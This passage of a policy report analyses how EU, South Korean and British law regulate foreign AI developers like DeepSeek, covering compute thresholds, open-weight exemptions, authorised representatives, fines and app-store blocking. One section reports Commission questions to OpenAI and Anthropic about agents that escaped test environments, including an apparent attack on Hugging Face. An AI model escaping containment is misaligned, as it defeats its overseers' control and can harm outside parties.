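The EU has no equivalent of the Chinese filing, so a developer can release a general-purpose model there without regulators' prior approval. The EU supervises these models after they enter the market, an approach closer to its treatment of toys than of medicines, which need authorisation before sale.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act sets out whom the Act covers, and it treats *models* and *AI systems* differently. A model is the trained network, and an AI system is the working product around it, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters or a program that ranks job applicants.

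The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the Union market, wherever the developer has its seat. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. Supplying it through an API or as a download counts. All five routes into a country described in the first section of this report can therefore bring a model within the Act.

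For AI systems, the Act also covers providers and users outside the Union if people use the system's *output* in the Union. Suppose a recruitment agency in Singapore ranks job applicants for a French employer. The agency runs the software in Singapore and sends only the ranking to Paris, but the Act covers both the agency and the maker of the software. Legislators added this rule so that European companies could not escape the Act by sending work abroad. The agency's duties would be substantial, since recruitment software is generally "high-risk" under the Act, but they apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

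The AI Act applies, roughly, to any AI system whose output reaches Europe, but this rule does not extend to the developer of the model inside the system. If nobody has placed the model in the agency's software on the Union market, its developer has no obligations under the Act, even though the model helped decide who got an interview in Paris.

### The compute thresholds

In July 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it intends to apply the Act to general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the Union must usually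 also appoint an authorised representative in the Union.

The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses *systemic risk*, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users.

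The notice may reach the Commission while the model is still in training. That gives officials time to ask questions, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission to reply before releasing the model.

Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on the developer's own calculations. The main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro alone came within three per cent of the threshold, and the guidelines count later training stages too. But they also accept an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 per cent, so a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would have some room to choose its assumptions.

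At present, the European Union's most demanding duties rest largely on what developers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups ask EU leaders to build the Union's capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results.

### Open-weight models

The Act exempts some open-weight developers from some of its requirements. A provider qualifies if it publishes the weights, with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, provide an information pack to companies that build on the model, or appoint an authorised representative. It must still have the copyright policy and the summary of training content.

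DeepSeek's MIT licence easily meets the test for the exemption, but Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for separate permission. Under the guidelines, a developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model itself, though it may sell optional services if the model stays free.

The exemption for open-weight models ends once a model poses systemic risk. This is reasonable enough, since a model that can help attackers is just as dangerous when it is free, and its developer can't take it back. But a foreign open-weight developer below the threshold needs no representative in Europe, so the Commission may have no one to contact except a head office in, for example, Hangzhou. Oddly, the developer has to appoint a representative only after its model has become powerful.

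### Developers that exclude the EU

A foreign developer can avoid the model rules by staying off the EU market. It can refuse European customers or publish weights under a licence that excludes the EU. The licence for several of Tencent's Hunyuan models, for example, doesn't cover the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

The Commission's guidelines are meant to close this gap. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the Union, including the use of its model in products for the Union market, and another company builds the model into such a product anyway, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties in the developer's place.

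Under the guidelines, a developer's exclusion of the EU market has to be thorough. Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama models withhold rights from people and companies based in the EU, but make an exception for end users of products that contain the models. An American company could therefore build such a model into an app and sell it in Spain with Meta's permission. This means Meta has not excluded the EU market in the guidelines' sense, and it probably remains the provider.

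An imported DeepSeek model makes a good worked example. Imagine that a software company in Munich builds V4.1-Flash into a customer-service product.

1. The model's training took roughly 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 43 times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model. It generates text, so it counts as one.
2. DeepSeek published the weights for anyone to download, with no exclusion of Europe, and also sells access to the model. It has placed the model on the Union market, and DeepSeek is the provider.
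3. The estimate is less than half of 10²⁵ FLOP, so there is no presumption of systemic risk unless the later training stages more than doubled the total.
4. The MIT licence brings the open-source exemption. DeepSeek owes a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.
5. The Munich company is the provider of an AI *system*. It must, for instance, make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine.

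If the Munich company fine-tunes the model, it normally stays a system provider. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that threshold is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use about 10²⁰ FLOP (6 × 16 billion × 1 billion), less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. To exceed it, the company would have to train the model on around 15 trillion tokens.

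The result changes a good deal with the licence and the amount of compute:

| Version of the example | Provider of the model | Duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
| MIT licence, 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Licence that clearly excludes the EU, same compute | The Munich company | Those two, plus technical documentation and information for others who build on the model |
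| MIT licence, more than 10²⁵ FLOP | DeepSeek | All basic duties, plus those for systemic risk |
| Licence that clearly excludes the EU, more than 10²⁵ FLOP | The Munich company | All basic duties, plus those for systemic risk |

In the second row, the licence shuts out a whole continent, so it is hardly "free and open-source" and the exemption probably does not apply. The Munich company would then have to document training it did not carry out and knows little about. It would also be breaching the developer's licence. Few lawyers would advise a client to go ahead, and the guideline may mainly deter companies from importing such models.

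That aim is defensible. Without the rule, a developer could exclude the European market in one sentence of its licence while its model spread there through other companies' products, and nobody would be responsible for it. The objection is that the rule fits poorly with the Act's definition of a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Munich company only adopted a model that someone else had developed. If the EU's Court of Justice ever has to choose between the guidelines and that definition, it could rule against the Commission.

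### The Commission's powers

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. This group includes DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but its V4 models must comply now.

| Article | Power over model providers | Limits when the developer is abroad |
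|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | A letter can cross a border, but the answers are hard to check |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an API or other means, including source code | A closed model needs the developer's cooperation |
| 93 | Request compliance or risk reduction, or that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A developer can switch off a hosted service but cannot recall downloaded weights |
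| 101 | Fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Collection depends on assets within reach |

Commission staff can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone, so for DeepSeek's models, Article 92 access matters mostly for what can't be learned from the weights.

On paper, the fine would be serious for DeepSeek. Three per cent of its turnover would be about $0.2 million for 2025 and less than $15 million for 2026, even on the generous projection in the previous section. The fixed maximum of €15 million is higher than both, and more than twice what DeepSeek reportedly earned in 2025. But it is smaller than any of the fines that EU regulators imposed on Clearview and have apparently not collected.

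The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice", to be used before formal powers. The talks are to continue, and perhaps intensify, after August. This approach suits a company with a Brussels office and a reputation to protect, but it is less promising with a developer that doesn't take part.

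The EU's AI Office has a small staff for supervising AI models. Agence Europe reported before the enforcement powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38. Even if all 38 joined that unit, it would have about 74 people to supervise the leading developers on three continents. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

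### The first requests for information

The Commission first used Article 91 in August 2026, but sources disagree about the day. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that the AI Office sent the requests for information on 24 August, while a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The first requests can't have been sent on 29 August, because Borak (2026) was already reporting them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler is also better placed to know, since he represents model providers before the AI Office. The mistake probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions the post and reports that the Commission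 confirmed the requests on 1 September.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen later divided them into about ten with the most advanced models, which had to answer questions on safety, and about twenty that had to explain their use of copyrighted training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq's briefing gives a figure of more than 30 for the copyright group alone, perhaps a confusion with the total. It describes these companies as having neither published a training summary nor joined the informal talks.

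The AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a model provider that ignores a request or sends misleading answers.

According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen said in an October interview that the recipients included Chinese developers, but she named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune had mentioned DeepSeek in July as one of the companies the AI Office would monitor, which makes it a plausible recipient, but nobody has confirmed that it got a letter.

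The publicly known follow-up concerns American companies. In an interview in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that companies had replied to the first requests and that her staff were studying the answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that on Friday 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, even though both companies had a duty to report serious incidents and had filed reports. If officials struggle to get complete information from two companies that signed the EU's code of practice and talk to them regularly, they will have even more difficulty with a developer in Hangzhou.

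The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. Some lawyers conclude that it can't, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official disagreed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules don't apply while the test is contained but do once the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

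For a model already on sale, the official has a good case, because the provider must manage its risks throughout its life. For an unreleased model, the official's argument relies on something like the effects principle instead of placing on the market. The Act's text doesn't obviously allow that, so a court may have to decide. On either reading, a foreign developer that keeps a powerful model in-house and under control stays outside the Act's model rules, and the Commission may never learn that the model exists.

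## Authorised representatives and domestic agents

A foreign developer is easier to regulate if someone in the country can deal with officials on its behalf. The EU's AI Act requires many foreign developers to appoint an *authorised representative*, and South Korean law has a similar role, the *domestic agent*. A subsidiary, a law firm or a company that represents many clients for a fee can fill this role.

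When a foreign developer has a domestic representative, officials can deliver formal notices to a local address without another government's help. They can also question the representative, who should have the developer's documents readily available.

### Appointment and duties under Article 54

If a laboratory in Toronto wants to sell access to a closed general-purpose model in Europe, Article 54 of the AI Act (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires it to appoint a representative based in the Union before placing the model on the market. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025. The laboratory appoints the representative through a written *mandate*, which states what the representative may do on its behalf. The AI Office can ask for a copy of the mandate in an official EU language.

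Besides forwarding letters, the representative has to verify that the laboratory has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties as a provider. Friedl, who co-wrote a briefing on the Act for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that these checks can require access to a wide range of internal documents. Even with that access, the representative would struggle to confirm a figure such as the number of training tokens.

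The representative keeps the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, so the file should stay in Europe even if the laboratory withdraws the model early. When the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must hand over whatever is necessary to show that the laboratory complies. It must also cooperate in any action that officials take over the model, even when another company has built the model into its own product. Officials can write to the representative instead of the laboratory, or to both.

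If the representative has reason to think that the laboratory is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The words "has reason to" prevent a representative from escaping this duty by ignoring evidence. But a representative that reports the laboratory loses a paying client. Its resignation also leaves the AI Office without a local contact just as a dispute begins, and Article 54 has no rule on who keeps the documents afterwards.

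None of this applies to an open-weight model that qualifies for the open-source exemption, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Liability of the representative

The Toronto laboratory's representative has a list of duties but apparently faces no EU fine if it neglects them or if the laboratory breaks the rules. Article 101 of the Act, which governs fines over general-purpose models, mentions only the provider. Friedl's briefing says that regulators can fine representatives as well as developers, and cites Article 99. That seems to be wrong for general-purpose models, because the relevant part of Article 99 concerns the representatives of companies that make high-risk AI *systems*.

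The same question arose earlier under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Article 27 requires a company outside the Union to name a representative there if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour, with an exception for occasional, low-risk use of data. The article doesn't make the representative liable for the company's breaches. But a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, says the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company doesn't comply.

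The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, changed its interpretation of representatives' liability. In its 2018 draft guidance, it said regulators could fine representatives just as they could fine the companies they represent. In the final version a year later, it said a regulator may send the company's fine to the representative's address, but the representative is directly liable only for its own duties, such as keeping records and supplying information.

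The English High Court reached a similar result in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021). Baldo Sansó Rondón objected to a profile of him in a database that an American company, World Compliance, sold to businesses for checks on their customers. He sued the company's representative in Britain instead of the company. Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out the claim. She accepted that a representative does more than pass on correspondence, but held that if lawmakers had meant representatives to be liable for a company's breaches, they would have said so clearly in the law's articles. The ruling doesn't bind EU courts, but its reasoning fits the AI Act well.

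EU lawmakers have made representatives liable in some sectors. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows regulators to hold a representative liable for a foreign platform's failures. Under the EU's rules on medical devices, a representative shares liability for a defective device if the foreign manufacturer has neglected its obligations. Medicines law goes further by requiring the company that holds the EU authorisation to be based in the Union.

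A model approval could copy the rule for medicines, with a local company that holds the approval and is legally responsible for the model. This would give the state local assets to seize, but it would also change which firms are willing to represent developers. A firm that charges a modest yearly fee won't risk a €15 million fine without a deposit or insurance from the developer. A developer with a poor reputation might find nobody willing to represent it. That could be a useful filter, but it would also shut out some honest laboratories that are small or unknown.

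### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 applies it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, a broad version of the effects principle. The lawyer 이 (2026) explains in the column *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that a foreign company can't avoid the Act by keeping its servers and offices outside Korea.

An AI company with no address or office in Korea must name a domestic agent if it meets any one of four tests:

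- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of at least 1 million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year;
- an earlier fine for ignoring an order to stop or correct a breach of the Act.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) describes the second test as based on domestic sales, but the lawyer's account of the decree describes it as based on revenue from AI services. The difference matters for DeepSeek, which might not meet the test if it covered only sales in Korea. DeepSeek's worldwide revenue for 2025 was about $7 million, according to figures in The Information, which is too close to the threshold to tell whether it met the revenue test. The decree converts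 foreign revenue at the previous year's average exchange rate, so a small change in the won could have put DeepSeek on either side. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek earned about ten times the threshold. On the lawyer's account, it should therefore need an agent from 2027 unless it opens an office in Korea.

The agent has three tasks. It submits the results of safety work on the most advanced models. It asks the science ministry to confirm whether a product counts as "high-impact" AI, a category that covers uses such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions. It also supports the safety measures for high-impact products, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

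For now, the first task may give agents little to do. It concerns models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and meet some further conditions. The government said in January that no model in the world qualified, according to 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025, so if that estimate is right, the further conditions must exclude Grok 4. V4-Pro is far below the compute threshold, so DeepSeek's agent would have no frontier safety results to submit and might only deal with questions about high-impact uses.

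If the agent breaks the law in these tasks, the Act treats the breach as the developer's own. This stops a developer from blaming a local law firm for a false report, but it doesn't make the firm liable for the developer's misconduct. Before the Act took effect, 곽 (2026), in *쿠팡처럼 외국 빅테크만 빠져나갈라… AI기본법 역차별 우려*, reported predictions that agents would be little more than a point of contact for head office, which the liability rule makes quite likely.

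| | AI Act, Article 54 | GDPR, Article 27 | Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can contact the representative | AI Office and national authorities | Regulators and individuals | The ministry; users can find the contact details online |
| Whose breaches it answers for | Apparently nobody's, as far as EU fines go | Its own | The developer answers for the agent |
| Largest fine for appointing nobody | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | 20 million won (about $15,000) |

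Korean officials can fine anyone at most 30 million won under the Act, and the decree sets a flat fine of 20 million won for failing to name an agent, even for repeat offences. The 20 million won fine is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the first revenue test. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so companies had no financial reason to name an agent quickly in 2026.

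By 7 August, Anthropic was the only foreign AI company that had both named a domestic agent and reported it to the ministry (이, 2026, *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*, ZDNet Korea). Google had applied and was supplying missing details, and OpenAI had not finished its filing. People in the industry thought that the companies saw little urgency because they already talked to the ministry regularly, and that some were waiting to see whether the rules would change.

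It is also not entirely clear whether the duty covers companies with a Korean subsidiary, since it falls on those with no address or office in the country. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea that this depends mainly on who runs the service. In the official's view, a company whose head office abroad runs the service needs an agent even if it has a Korean subsidiary. A bill from May 2026 would require companies to appoint their Korean subsidiary as agent if they have one, name a responsible member of staff and keep a permanent line of contact.

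Korea's privacy law already requires a foreign company that must appoint a domestic agent to name its Korean subsidiary, if it has one. Before that rule took effect in October 2025, the privacy regulator found 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had a Korean subsidiary but had named a law firm or another company as their agent. The preference for a subsidiary makes sense because a law firm can pass on a letter, but a subsidiary has managers who work for the group and assets the group owns.

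From 21 January 2027, a third Korean law will require large foreign online sellers and platforms to appoint an agent to deal with consumers and the competition regulator. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, includes OpenAI among these companies. One of the tests is an average of 1 million Korean users a *month*, which is much easier to meet than the AI Basic Act's million a day. The regulator will give companies three months to adjust, but the appointment deadline won't move, and an official promised immediate investigations of companies that ignore it.

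### DeepSeek's representatives

When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, the company had no representative in the EU. Luxembourg's privacy regulator said on 3 February that this made it "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), the Greek regulator ordered DeepSeek on 21 May to appoint a representative, and DeepSeek replied on 28 May that it had chosen Prighter, a company in Vienna. Greece closed its inquiry into the missing representative the next day, almost four months after Italy had banned the service.

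The appointment gave Europeans an address for their requests, which DeepSeek's privacy policy now lists, but little else changed. The Berlin regulator had asked DeepSeek on 6 May to bring its data transfers to China into line with EU law or withdraw its app, and by late June DeepSeek had done neither. Italy's ban remained in force in January 2026. From March 2025, DeepSeek offered Korean users a way to keep their prompts out of training, but its privacy policy of December 2025 still had no clear equivalent for Europeans.

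The representative also didn't simplify supervision. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in the EU deals mostly with one lead regulator. A representative doesn't count as an establishment, so DeepSeek still has to deal with each national regulator separately. Christakis and Raj cite reports that several authorities could act against DeepSeek at once because it had no representative, but the reason was that it had no main establishment in the EU.

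In Korea, DeepSeek had a representative under the privacy law by late February 2025 and settled most of its dispute with the regulator by the end of April. The appointment looks more like a result of DeepSeek's willingness to cooperate than the cause of it, because the regulator first reached the company by e-mail and DeepSeek admitted early on that it had neglected Korean law. Christakis and Raj attribute the contrast with Europe partly to the Korean regulator's reputation for tough enforcement. They also allow that a young company with fewer than 200 staff may have been unable to handle so many regulators at once.

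DeepSeek appointed Prighter as its representative under the GDPR, but the AI Act requires a separate mandate. DeepSeek may not need an AI Act representative, because V4.1-Flash appears to qualify for the open-source exemption, as does V4-Pro if its total training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. If V4-Pro's later training stages took it over that threshold, DeepSeek should have appointed a representative before releasing it.

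### Developers that appoint nobody

In 2021 the Dutch privacy regulator announced a fine of €525,000 against Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and telephone numbers and had no representative in the EU. It also ordered the site to appoint one, with a further €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000. Collecting such a fine abroad brings the same difficulties as in the Clearview case. A representative is supposed to give the state a hold over a foreign company, but the state already needs some hold over the company to make it appoint one.

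Christakis and Raj nevertheless call the GDPR duty an important enforcement lever, and the Greek order supports their view. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy that EU law didn't apply to it, yet in May it named a representative within a week of being told to. A clear order can therefore move a reluctant company, at least when complying is easy, but DeepSeek did not make the more burdensome changes that Berlin wanted.

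Sceptics argue that the duty binds only companies that were already willing to comply. Korea's experience is in one way worse, because even Google and OpenAI, which were willing to talk, hadn't completed a simple filing after six months. But Korea had suspended its fines, so the delay is better evidence of what happens when a deadline isn't enforced than of how agent requirements work in general. The end of the grace period will be a better test, though a $15,000 fine is unlikely to persuade many companies to comply.

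A stronger design would require a local business to check that the foreign developer has appointed a representative. The AI Act will require companies to do this before they import a high-risk AI system into the EU, but it has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. A licensing law could give the same task to cloud companies and app stores, so that a developer without a representative would lose customers even if it never paid a fine.

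## Blocking a foreign service through app stores and websites

The main way to block DeepSeek's own app and website is through app stores and internet providers. If a regulator can order these companies to stop carrying a service, it doesn't need the developer to cooperate or even respond.

Privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Berlin acted against DeepSeek in 2025, and their cases show how blocking works in practice. The cases are a poor guide to how a regulator would judge an application for a safety approval, because they concerned DeepSeek's handling of personal data and did not require regulators to assess its models' capabilities.

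### What an order can stop

An app store can withdraw an app in one country and leave it available everywhere else. Internet providers can block a website in several ways. When someone types a site's name, their device asks a directory, usually run by the provider, for the site's numerical address. The provider can refuse to give it, but the user can switch to another directory in a minute. Blocking the numerical address is harder to avoid, though it may also cut off unrelated sites that share it. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, gets around both kinds of block.

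| Way of using the model | Order to app stores | Order to internet providers |
|---|---|---|
| New copy of the app | Stopped for most people | The app installs but can't connect |
| App already on a phone | Goes on working | Stops working without a VPN |
| Website | Unaffected | Stops working without a VPN |
| API | Unaffected | Stops if the order covers its address; foreign resellers still work |
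| Downloaded weights | Unaffected | Unaffected |

An order to the app stores alone leaves most of the service running. It can leave people who already have the app slightly worse off, because they may stop receiving security updates. It also misses phones that don't depend on Apple's or Google's store. Christakis and Raj report that some Huawei phones come with DeepSeek already installed.

### Italy's ban

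On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, reports that its staff found the app gone from both stores and the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer leading to it. But the website still worked, and people with accounts could log in. New users had trouble registering only because DeepSeek was limiting registrations after what it called large-scale malicious attacks. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy and prohibited both companies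 from processing those people's data, with immediate effect.

The Garante announced in its press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it had blocked DeepSeek. This overstated the order, which is addressed only to the two Chinese companies and gives no instructions to Apple, Google or any internet provider. DeepSeek had already removed its app from the stores before the order was issued. Closing the website as well required either DeepSeek's compliance or a further order to Italian internet providers. The Garante warned the companies of criminal penalties and fines if they disobeyed, but Italy would have as much trouble enforcing these as it has had with Clearview.

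DeepSeek's legal argument was weak but not absurd. Under one of the GDPR's recitals, a company is not considered to be offering services to people in the Union merely because they can open its website. The Garante's order addresses this point only briefly. The best evidence against DeepSeek was that its app had been available in Italian app stores until that week.

### South Korea's suspension

Two days after telling Italy that European law did not apply to it, DeepSeek admitted to South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission that it had overlooked Korean law. The commission had found that DeepSeek was passing users' personal data, including the text of their prompts, to other companies without the users' consent. One recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, which belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said that it used Volcano Engine's services for security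 and to improve its interface, but the commission saw no need to send whole prompts.

On 15 February DeepSeek followed the commission's recommendation and withdrew its app from Korean app stores. People who already had the app could still use it, so the suspension limited DeepSeek's growth in Korea more than its existing use.

DeepSeek then addressed the commission's complaints. On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean, with the retention periods and contact details that the law requires. It added age checks, fixed security weaknesses, and on 10 April stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. The commission published its findings on 24 April and told DeepSeek to destroy the data it had already passed on. DeepSeek accepted, and the app returned to the stores on 28 April after 72 days. The company had to report on its compliance within 60 days, and the commission planned to inspect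 it at least twice a year.

After the app returned, the commission kept some leverage because its recommendations had become binding orders and it could ask for another suspension. But it had no more control over Apple and Google than the Garante did, and in both countries DeepSeek itself chose to remove the app from the stores.

### Why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul

Christakis and Raj suggest two reasons for DeepSeek's cooperation besides the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement. Korean law ties foreign companies more firmly to a local representative, and Korea may have been worth more to DeepSeek than any single European country.

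The commission does have a record of enforcement. In January 2025, shortly before DeepSeek's first reply, it ordered Alipay, the Chinese payment company, to destroy a customer-scoring model built on data from users of Korea's Kakao Pay. But the Garante had a similar reputation, having suspended ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It could also threaten DeepSeek with a larger fine, because the maximum under the relevant part of the GDPR is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Korean law generally capped privacy fines at 3 per cent of turnover, which would have been a minor fine given DeepSeek's small revenue.

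The argument about representatives doesn't fit the dates, because Korea's rule on subsidiaries took effect months after DeepSeek had settled. DeepSeek also doesn't seem to have had a Korean subsidiary. The value of the Korean market is harder to judge. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes DeepSeek's uptake there as minimal even after the app came back, but DeepSeek may have hoped for more in February.

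A simpler explanation is that the Korean commission asked for things DeepSeek could do fairly easily. It wanted a translated policy, an opt-out, age checks and an end to one flow of data, and it didn't require DeepSeek to move its servers out of China. In its order, Italy's Garante objected to the storage of data in China and gave no list of changes that would end the ban. The Garante had given OpenAI such a list in 2023, and OpenAI made the changes and had its service back within weeks.

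DeepSeek has also cooperated in Italy when the demand was modest. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate consumer case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers can be wrong. By 14 February 2025, about two weeks after denying that the GDPR applied, DeepSeek had also added a section for European users to its privacy policy, with a legal basis for each use of their data. DeepSeek's responses to South Korea and Italy therefore differed less than the first exchange of letters suggests. The cases are few and differ in several ways, so it's impossible to say how much each factor mattered.

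### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner was the only one of these regulators to go to the app stores directly. After DeepSeek failed to act on her request of 6 May, she sent notices on 27 June to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which run the two stores in Europe. The press release from her office (BlnBDI), *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025), describes the app as illegal content because DeepSeek unlawfully transferred users' data to China.

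She relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which requires companies that host other people's content to let anyone report illegal content. The company must consider the report carefully and give a decision. People normally use Article 16 to report things like counterfeit handbags or threatening posts, and a regulator's notice has no more legal force than a private citizen's.

A notice can still put pressure on the company. A host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, and after a good notice it can no longer claim ignorance. But a notice has this effect only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination", and the Berlin complaint needed a good deal of examination.

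The commissioner's case rested on the GDPR's rules for transfers of data to countries outside the Union. Christakis and Raj point to official European guidance under which no such transfer occurs when a user in Berlin, for example, sends data directly to a foreign company. The GDPR's other rules, including those on security and transparency, still apply to that company. The commissioner's office can partly answer this objection because it also alleged that DeepSeek passed the data on to Chinese processors, and a handover from one company to another can count as a transfer. Still, a store's lawyers could reasonably say that the app was not obviously illegal.

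They could also point to TikTok. Ireland's regulator had found TikTok's transfers of data to China unlawful, but the app was still in the stores. The BlnBDI's *TikTok muss Nutzer:innen über Datenübermittlungen nach China informieren* (2025), a December press release, says that the transfers were continuing while the courts considered the case. It would have been odd for Apple to remove DeepSeek on one regulator's opinion and keep TikTok after a formal decision. A block would also have been new, since regulators usually punish GDPR breaches with fines, as heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* noted at the time.

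Both companies refused to remove the app, according to *Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre*, a 2026 report on the German site iphone-ticker. The commissioner then planned to make Apple and Google review the case again through the internal complaint systems that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to have. If they still refused, she intended to take the case to an independent dispute body under Article 21. There is no public sign of a result from either step. Even if she won before the dispute body, the stores would not have to act, because the Act gives these bodies no power to impose a binding settlement. A binding decision would have to come from a court.

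The stores' refusal was probably right under current law. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that such notices could turn Apple and Google into judges of complex privacy disputes, and that an app might become "illegal" in one EU country but remain acceptable in another. iphone-ticker reasonably asked why Apple removes apps so readily elsewhere. Shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. But Chinese law required those apps to have official permission, which a store can check in minutes against a list of approved services. To comply with the Berlin notice, a store had to decide a disputed point of European law.

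### Court orders against intermediaries

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, a stronger tool. If a foreign service keeps breaking its duties under the Act, Ofcom can ask a court to act against the companies the service depends on. The Act covers illegal content and the protection of children on social networks, search engines and some other services.

A *service restriction order* targets businesses that help a service operate or make money, such as payment companies and advertisers. If that would not be enough to prevent significant harm to people in Britain, Ofcom can seek an *access restriction order*, which requires app stores or internet providers to impede access to the service. The court must find, among other things, that the order is proportionate. Ofcom can also ask for interim orders in urgent cases.

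| | Berlin's Article 16 notice | British access restriction order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the service broke the law | The app store | The court, on Ofcom's application |
| Companies it can reach | Hosts of content, including app stores | App stores, internet providers and others that control access |
| What the company must do | Consider the notice and give a decision | Carry out the order |
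| Protection for the developer | The store's own complaint process | A court's test of proportionality |

The British Act would not have settled Berlin's complaint, because it isn't a privacy law and covers only some AI chatbots. But a licensing law could use the same enforcement process and make offering an unapproved model the breach. The court's question would then be fairly simple, since the regulator would already have decided whether to approve the model. The developer could challenge that decision separately.

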